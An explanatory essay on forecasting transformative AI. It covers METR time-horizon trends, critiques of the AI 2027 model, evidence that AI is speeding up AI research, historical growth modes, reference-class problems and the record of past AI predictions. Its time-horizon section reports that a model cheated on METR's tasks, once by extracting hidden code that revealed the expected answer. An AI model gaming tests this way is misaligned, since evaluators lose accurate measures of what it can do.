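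The fastest rate may also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, using METR's own data, that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the doublings behind the 89-day figure required less improvement than later ones. However, the models have been past 30 minutes for a while, and their horizon has kept rising quickly.

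Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that calling AI progress exponential requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat, and no measure of AI has that property. This is a good objection to calling a model a "big leap" because its time horizon doubled. It matters less for predicting when AI will do a month's work, because the length of that work is measured in hours.

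A trend provides the early test that some theories of doom lack. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI models should be completing half of all month-long software tasks by about May 2027, and if they can do only two-day tasks by then, the forecast has failed. But checking this requires someone to build month-long tasks and measure how long people take to complete them, and tests have been becoming obsolete faster than METR can replace them. When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

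METR released a new version in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is much harder to train one this way to choose a research direction.

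### The curves behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. The authors presented that year as plausible, not as their median. The story relied on a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does the coding in AI research thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of the model's two versions took METR's 80% horizon, then about 15 minutes, and extended its trend to the length the forecasters thought would be enough for a superhuman coder.

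Nikola Jurkovic put the required task length at six weeks, and Eli Lifland put it at ten years. Ten years is about 80 times as long, so reaching it takes 6.3 more doublings, or about two more years at four months each. METR's data couldn't settle the disagreement, because a trend in task length doesn't show which length is enough.

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the code and published a long critique. The main target was a curve that got about 40% of the probability, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total is

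4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

after which the horizon is infinite. As with Chalmers' self-accelerating computers, the end comes after a fixed time, and the starting horizon makes no difference to it. A model that could handle only tasks of a nanosecond would also reach infinity in 45 months. When another reader changed the starting point in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

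The 10% therefore mattered a great deal, yet the forecasters had entered both it and the starting horizon as exact numbers. The physicist found that a curve of this kind, with its numbers adjusted, fitted METR's past data very well, and that another accelerating curve fitted equally well. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives one of a few months. METR's long-run exponential would have reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, while an S-curve that flattened soon would never reach either.

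The model also fitted the past badly in places. It assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, and when the physicist ran it backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%. For the more elaborate version, which the forecasters preferred, the write-up presented a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates.

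Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, paid the critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed to correct the write-up, and Lifland withdrew one of the arguments for the accelerating curve. He had already been working on a revision that put a range on the 10% and moved his median for the superhuman coder to around 2030. They did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they asked what better model people should use. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that assumes much less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The new model's dates for full automation were about three years later than the old one's.

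The critic offered no rival model and, like Sarma and colleagues, preferred plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Some decisions still depend on a date, and the authors are right that pointing out flaws in their estimate doesn't supply a better one. But the two curves that fit equally well greatly weaken any claim that the measurements support a particular year rather than "possibly quite soon". The narrower date ranges came from the assumption that progress would accelerate, and in 2025 the evidence for that was thin.

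### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An AI that completed month-long programming tasks half the time would be extremely useful but far from superintelligent. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon afterwards nearly always rely on Good's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2026, people outside the AI companies got their first detailed look at whether this loop has begun.

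For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they had access to unreleased models and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with a rough guess of 80%. People still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

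Many forecasters hadn't expected this. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.)

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every company's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto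 freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He may be right, but the public has to take METR's word for the most important judgement in the assessment, and METR admits that the evidence it saw could be interpreted in several ways.

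In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because making programmers 12 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster. The programmers may just spend longer waiting for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that between March and October the share of the company's research tasks that its coding agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models.

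In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks figures like these refute the famous charts. He estimates that AI working inside the companies succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for badly specified tasks, and nine minutes at Google. By these estimates, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, and the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. METR had warned that people who know a project might be up to ten times faster than the people whose work it timed, but that accounts for only part of the gap.

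A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmarks, doubling every four months, it would lag by about 20 months, and superintelligence would come a little later than the charts suggest. Naam's case therefore depends on his second finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts imply.

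OpenAI's percentages suggest that the answer depends on how much reliability one requires. Fitting the curve given above to each month's two points, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a crude fit to four numbers, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it matches both sides' impressions, with the agents getting much better at sometimes finishing long jobs but hardly any better at finishing short ones dependably. The first kind of progress may be enough if research mainly needs many attempts and an easy way to pick the good ones, but not if a single unnoticed mistake can waste a week's computing.

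Naam also doubts that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. He thinks much of it came from catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a large part of the acceleration. METR's finding doesn't quite contradict theirs, because it rules out only faster growth in computing used for training, and companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

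Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, the loop may not keep going. Suppose one round of improvements takes 12 months and doubles the speed of research. If each round needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If each round needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows down. The first doubling looks the same in both cases, so METR's figure of 1.9 can't distinguish them. To do that, we would need to know how fast the remaining problems get harder, and whether research will run short of something AI can't supply, such as chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during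 the assessment. Anthropic redacted this analysis, among others.

Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their timelines substantially. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, says that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also calls for far more and better evidence. The calculation is naive because it assumes that AI speeds up the work at least as fast as the work gets harder.

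In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, the blogger who reported METR's surprise, largely agrees with the direction but thinks some people are overreacting. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows the work down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028.

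## Past economic transformations, and the choice between reference classes

If AI takes over AI research, progress may depart from every trend measured so far, so forecasters have to use earlier upheavals to estimate how fast the world would change. Some look at the arrival of farming and industry, after which the world economy grew much faster. One can argue from these cases that the economy will double in weeks. Others look at steam power and electricity, which took decades to change how people worked, and from these one can argue that AI will also take decades to spread.

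### Growth modes

The best-known work on the first set is *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) by Robin Hanson, one of Davidson's reviewers. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time the estimates come from population figures, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so population grew with output.

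Hanson prefers a model in which history has three modes of growth, each with a fixed doubling time. Dividing each doubling time by the next shows how many times faster growth is in the later mode.

| Mode | Became dominant | Output doubles every | Doublings so far | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 | |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 | 246 times |
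| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | 144 times |

If the next jump is as large as one of these two, output will double every 9 to 16 days. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow by a factor of several million in a year. In the abstract for the final version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

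The last row of the table looks odd, because factories are much older than 2020 and world output has never doubled in 6.3 years. Both figures come from the way Hanson joins one mode to the next. If *x* is what the old mode would produce and *y* is what the new one would, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is simple addition. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit had *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In this model, the world economy was therefore still in the middle of a long transition in 2000 and had not yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time. It has shown no sign of reaching that rate, since output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

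With the observed doubling time of about 15 years, the jump from farming to industry is 61-fold instead of 144-fold, and the next doubling time would be between three weeks and three months. Hanson also started from 15 years when he retold the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, but he still gave a range of a week to a month, which fits the 6.3-year figure better.

The dates are much less certain than the speeds. To estimate a date, Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for about as many doublings as an earlier one did. But industry has already gone through more doublings than either foraging or farming, so in his preferred model the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. He gets a future date, 2072, by adding a still earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times. Other versions of the calculation give dates ranging from 1963 to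 2162.

Hanson also checked what he would have predicted from data up to 1900. His preferred model would have predicted 22-fold growth in world output over the following century, but output actually grew 37-fold. It would have put the new doubling time at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but the transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

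The model does not include AI. Hanson argues separately that a gain in one small sector can't speed up the whole economy, but a machine substitute for human labour could, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. The machines would only have to match people, so the jump in growth could come well before superintelligence.

Hanson's prediction in *Testing My Growth Model* is at least falsifiable. He says that within a century or so the economy should change, over five years, to doubling every month or faster.

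### One accelerating curve

In 2020 David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, described the same history with a single curve instead of several modes. If *y* is world output, its growth rate *g* is

g = s × yᴮ

where *s* is a constant. When *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes. When *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Roodman puts *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output makes growth about 1.46 times as fast, and the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. As with Chalmers' self-accelerating computers, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time.

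Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, hoping that they would make infinite output avoidable. But in the fitted model, output still most likely becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. That probability holds only if the model is right, and a forecaster should assign a much higher probability to the model being wrong.

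There are good reasons to doubt the curve. Roodman refitted it to the data before each date and compared what happened next with thousands of simulated futures. If the model were right, the real outcomes would be spread evenly among the simulated ones. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and four results in a row since 1990 were low. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 also requires growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, but the economy had grown by less than 4% a year over the previous 19 years.

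In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but the curve fitted the past well. Even so, the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### How much the early data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. He found very little evidence for it, though nobody doubts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution itself.

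Much of the early data is close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman quotes a standard atlas of population history: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." When Garfinkel fitted the curve to population data that stopped at 1700, his estimate of the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range easily includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate.

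He also distrusts how people choose the curve. If something has recently started growing much faster, a curve that shoots up to infinity is often the simplest fit. He thinks the usual cause is a one-off change, in which case the curve predicts badly.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on Garfinkel's draft, replied that a story with two sudden jumps isn't simpler, because it has more parameters to adjust. He said these should make it fit the data better, but it still fits the years after 1500 badly. He accepted that the data from before 1500 were too noisy to settle the matter. He didn't trust the dates from Roodman's model, and said Roodman didn't either. His conclusion from history was "maybe, maybe not", which he thought was a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

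Garfinkel's conclusion was surprisingly close to Hanson's. He wrote that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance that it will jump at least once more should be above 50%. But that probability has no deadline attached, and two jumps are too few to estimate when another would happen.

The estimated chance of another jump also depends heavily on the unit of counting. Hanson's table shows two jumps in about two million years, during which output doubled about 26 times. If the next doubling takes 19 years, as the last one did, the chance of a jump in that time is about 1 in 50,000 counting by years and about 1 in 13 counting by doublings. Davidson met the same difficulty when he had to choose between counting years and counting researchers. Doublings are the better choice if a larger economy produces more attempts at new ways of growing, which is plausible. Still, both calculations use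 the same history, and the whole difference between them comes from a theory about what causes jumps.

### Steam, electricity and slow factories

Economists call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies, because people can use them almost everywhere in the economy. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another twenty years for them to reach half. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

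Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. But few owners would tear down a building that still made money, and managers and engineers needed years to learn to design the new kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in "AI as Normal Technology". They treat inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. They expect adoption to take decades, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity as normal, so a normal technology can still be important. In a joint essay in late 2025, they and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would be a normal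 technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI wouldn't be one if people built and deployed it in the near future. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about whether people will build and deploy strong AGI that soon.

Hanson's own evidence supports the slow view for most inventions. He notes that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology affected it much, even though computers spread during that period. He thinks that fire, writing, computers and plastics all left the basic growth rate unchanged. His growth modes can't show how often a great invention changes that rate, because he selected the cases in which it had changed.

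Estimating how often inventions transform society requires counting the ones that changed little as well. Freitas-Groff tried this with lists of past inventions in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, and his estimates of the chance that a major invention transforms society ranged from about 1% to 18%. He says that his judgments of which inventions were major and which had transformed society were subjective.

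Whether AI is more like the electric motor or more like farming depends largely on whether people or AI systems do the work of adapting to it. People had to redesign factories for the electric motor, and they did it slowly. If AI systems could do the redesigning, and if companies could copy a trained worker as easily as a file, much of the delay that David described would disappear. Hanson expects this, pointing out that making a machine worker takes far less time than raising and educating a human one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a hospital or a regulator won't trust a new system sooner just because the system can write instructions for its own use.

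A fast sector could also grow unnoticed inside a slow economy. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. But a sector that starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year needs more than six years to reach that share. Until then, someone watching only total output would see nothing unusual.

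Neither set of cases gives the date of an invention. David's delay starts when the power stations open, so it can't be used to predict when the dynamo would be invented. Hanson does give dates, but they are for faster growth, and he doesn't trust them much. Someone could consistently expect superintelligence in 2030 and a slow spread afterwards, or superintelligence in 2090 and an economy that then doubles every fortnight. Slow adoption could delay the invention only indirectly, for instance by leaving AI companies short of money for research.

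### Why nobody can simply look up the right class

Philosophers have known about the difficulty of choosing a reference class since the nineteenth century. The logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, we would expect Madeira to harm him based on the first figure and help him based on the second, even though both figures are correct.

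The obvious remedy is to look at English people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule works for John Smith if enough patients like him have gone to Madeira, but it fails for superintelligence because the narrowest class has no members and each wider class adds cases that resemble superintelligence less.

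Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that the problem remains even if probability is treated as a degree of belief instead of a frequency, because someone whose beliefs are meant to track the evidence still has to choose which part of it to start from. He concluded that the basic kind of probability is conditional. John Smith has one chance of getting better given that he is English, and another given that he has tuberculosis. Similarly, a forecaster can give one chance of explosive growth given that AI resembles farming, and another given that it resembles electricity. This makes the assumption behind each number explicit, but the forecaster still has to decide which number to act on.

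In a debate, that gap makes it easy for each side to choose the reference class that supports what it already believes. People who expect an explosion cite the Industrial Revolution, and skeptics cite the dynamo. Forecasters call this "reference-class tennis".

Freitas-Groff thinks comparing reference classes is still useful, because some are more plausible than others and listing them at least shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. He estimated a prior for the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction by 2070, using several kinds of past event, including the arrival of unusually intelligent species, known threats such as asteroids, dangerous inventions and faulty products. The prior ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined them.

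Some of the spread in the estimates comes from using different reference classes. Known threats to humanity gave an average of about 0.005% over fifty years, and earlier inventions gave about 4%. The 4% mostly reflects the formula used to calculate it. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from a prior under which *n* inventions without an extinction leave a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. A forecaster can therefore lower the estimate by listing more inventions that people once feared. A list of seven gives about 6%, and a list of eighty gives about 0.6%.

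The spread is just as wide within a single class. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only case that resembles AGI, that suggests a figure of 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they haven't driven any species to extinction. Dividing that same 50% by the eight species of great ape lowers it to about 6%, and dividing it by roughly 450 species of primate lowers it to about 0.1%.

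Extinction is an extreme case because, when an event has never happened, small choices can change its estimated probability by a factor of a thousand. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control, and those estimates ranged only from 5% to 60%. Changing the reference class should likewise affect most timelines less than it affects estimates of extinction risk.

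### Averaging, declaring and scoring

The simplest way to settle a disagreement about reference classes is to average their estimates, but the result depends on the type of average. For the fifty-year risk, the weighted arithmetic mean of Freitas-Groff's estimates is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%, a difference of more than a factor of 100. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, while a very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. Whichever average he uses, Freitas-Groff also has to choose how much weight to give each class.

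Averaging also makes little sense when the reference classes give very different predictions. If growth modes suggest that output will double in two weeks and ordinary technologies suggest twenty years, the average is about ten years, which neither class predicts. It is better to keep the two predictions separate and give each a probability. Roodman does roughly this. He finds it plausible that the great accelerations are all in the past, but he argues that putting even a little weight on the explosive model greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes. Someone who gives that model 5% should take a 5% chance of upheaval seriously, though the historical record doesn't show that 5% is the right weight.

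Another remedy is to name the reference class before working out the answer, as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results. This would stop a forecaster from trying six classes and publishing the one that suits them. It would help less in this debate, because everyone already knows that electricity gives a slow answer and the Industrial Revolution a fast one. Naming the class also leaves many choices open. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) used growth modes to suggest a faster economy within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published the same month, combined historical trends with a theory of investment and suggested about a century and a half. By 2000, Hanson had lowered his estimate of the doubling time to a week or two. He was open about all of this,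 but his answer still changed a great deal. The remedy would work better if two opponents agreed on the classes, data and weights before either of them calculated an answer.

The remaining option is to test the classes on the past, as forecasters do when they have plenty of cases. Growth modes allow only a very small test. Suppose someone in 1700 had Hanson's figures for foraging and farming and expected the next change to be like the last one. Farming had sped growth up 246 times and had a doubling time of 909 years, so they would have predicted a new doubling time of 909/246, or 3.7 years. Hanson's model gives 6.3 years and the observed figure is about 15, so the prediction would have been too short by a factor of two to four, which is impressive for a guess about an unimaginable economy. They could have predicted the date from the length of the foraging era, which lasted 8.9 doublings.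 Farming began in about 4900 BC, and 8.9 doublings of 909 years from then end around AD 3200, so they would have expected industry more than a thousand years too late.

The reference class of general-purpose technologies is easier to test because it has more members. Historians could check whether the delays with steam predicted the delays with electricity, and whether those predicted the delays with computers. If so, that would show that the class predicts its own members well, but not that AI belongs to it, since people did the reorganizing in every earlier case. Better evidence on whether AI belongs would come from checking whether companies that let AI systems reorganize their work finish in months while their competitors take years.

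## The record of past predictions, and the claim that they fall within the predictor's lifetime

There are no past cases of superintelligence, but people have published many predictions of human-level machines since the 1950s, and anyone can check the ones whose dates have passed. Sceptics who do so often explain the misses by saying that people who hope a technology will save them from death predict it for just before they expect to die.

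### The Maes-Garreau law

This explanation goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers, once a superhuman AI had worked out how. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, she had taken everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying, and in every case the predicted year matched the year that person would turn seventy.

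Kevin Kelly (2007) turned this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. According to Kelly's law, most favourable predictions about future technology are supposed to come true by that date.

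The evidence for this claim is thin. Maes didn't write up her talk or keep her data, so nobody can check Brooks's summary. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and half of them gave a date within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everybody lives to 100. That is a generous lifespan, and half is still less than "most". Kelly admits that he hasn't looked at many other predictions to confirm the law.

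Kelly also changed Maes's claim. She said that the dates fell near the end of the predictor's life, whereas his law allows any date before death. A thirty-year-old who expects the singularity in ten years fits Kelly's law but contradicts Maes's claim. Kelly suggests a second cause besides the wish to live for ever, which is that we find it hard to imagine the world after our own deaths and so place the events we can imagine before them.

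Whether some famous predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. The ages are those the predictors had reached, or would have reached, in the final year of each prediction.

| Predictor | Prediction | Age by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Progress resembles "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | 187 | Wrong |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | 69 | Wrong |
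| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | 84 | Didn't happen |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 86 | Not before 2005, as he expected; otherwise open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 81 | Deadline not reached |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | 97 | Deadline not reached |

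Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, is the only one who fits Maes's figure of seventy. Everyone except Adams fits Kelly's figure of 100. In 1996, Yudkowsky gave a date of 2021, when he would be about 42. His prediction fits Kelly's law, but the date is too early for a last-minute rescue from death.

### Testing the law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) carried out the first systematic test in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

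Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. When people dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he left their date unchanged because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. Some of this took guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the method could treat "within about 100 years" as fifty years and "in about 100 years" as a hundred, though the speakers probably meant much the same.

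Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. They don't give the share to expect by chance, but if the dates were spread evenly over the fifty years around each expected death, 20% would land in that ten-year window. So the data show no sign of the cluster that Maes reported.

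AI Impacts cleaned up the same data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and adding a few missing predictions, which left 65. The correlation between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own life, a thirty-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a seventy-year-old about ten, and the correlation would be close to −1.

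These tests rule out a strong version of Maes's claim for human-level AI, but they could have missed a weak tendency. With 65 people at most, a true correlation of −0.2 could easily produce a measured correlation of −0.017. A few predictions for the very distant future could also hide a pattern among the rest. These predictions pull the average date in the cleaned data to 2067, although the median is 2037.

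Kelly's version is consistent with both test results. Suppose everyone says "in twenty years", whatever their age. The correlation with age is then zero, and few of the predicted dates fall near the end of the predictor's life. Yet nearly everybody under sixty expects to live to see the event, so most predictions fit Kelly's law even if nobody considered their own lifespan when making them.

The tests also concern human-level AI, while Maes asked about copying a mind. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that copying a mind might save someone from dying, but a machine with human abilities wouldn't do so directly. The law could therefore hold for predictions of copying, or of the singularity, and still fail for human-level AI. AI Impacts suggests that a better test of wishful thinking would be to check whether people who expect AI to be good for the world also expect it sooner.

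### Always about twenty years away

A rival joke about AI is that it is always fifteen to twenty-five years off. A date in that range is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the pattern. In their data, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

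The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years or more, and as a group their predictions looked almost the same as those of journalists and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a strong hint that experts and non-experts arrive at their dates in similar ways, though they accepted that the experts might still be more accurate.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to predict AI badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they quickly learn whether they were right. Most people who forecast AI never learn this. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". A studio can roughly predict when it will finish a video game, because most of the work is familiar. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859,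 because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. Many forecasters have said that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's processing power. That treats AI as pure grind, and they often don't explain why it would need no new insight.

But a forecaster can keep moving the date back in good faith. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* observes that some reasonable priors look the same after time has passed. Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate of 3% a year will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead. They would have said 1993 in 1970, 2013 in 1990 and 2033 in 2010. These forecasts look like the joke, but the belief behind them never changed. A critic can fairly complain that it should have, since AI changed so much over those forty years, and an unchanged belief may mean the forecaster is ignoring the evidence.

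Armstrong and Sotala compared all 95 predictions with the 15 that had already failed. They found a similar mix of short and long timelines in both sets, and concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts disagrees because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. If the failures resemble the whole set, earlier and later predictors must have behaved differently, which is some reason to think the later ones may not share the earlier errors.

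AI Impacts compared earlier and later predictions of how long AI would take to arrive. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave a similar spread of waits, though most were made within about twenty years of each other. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64.

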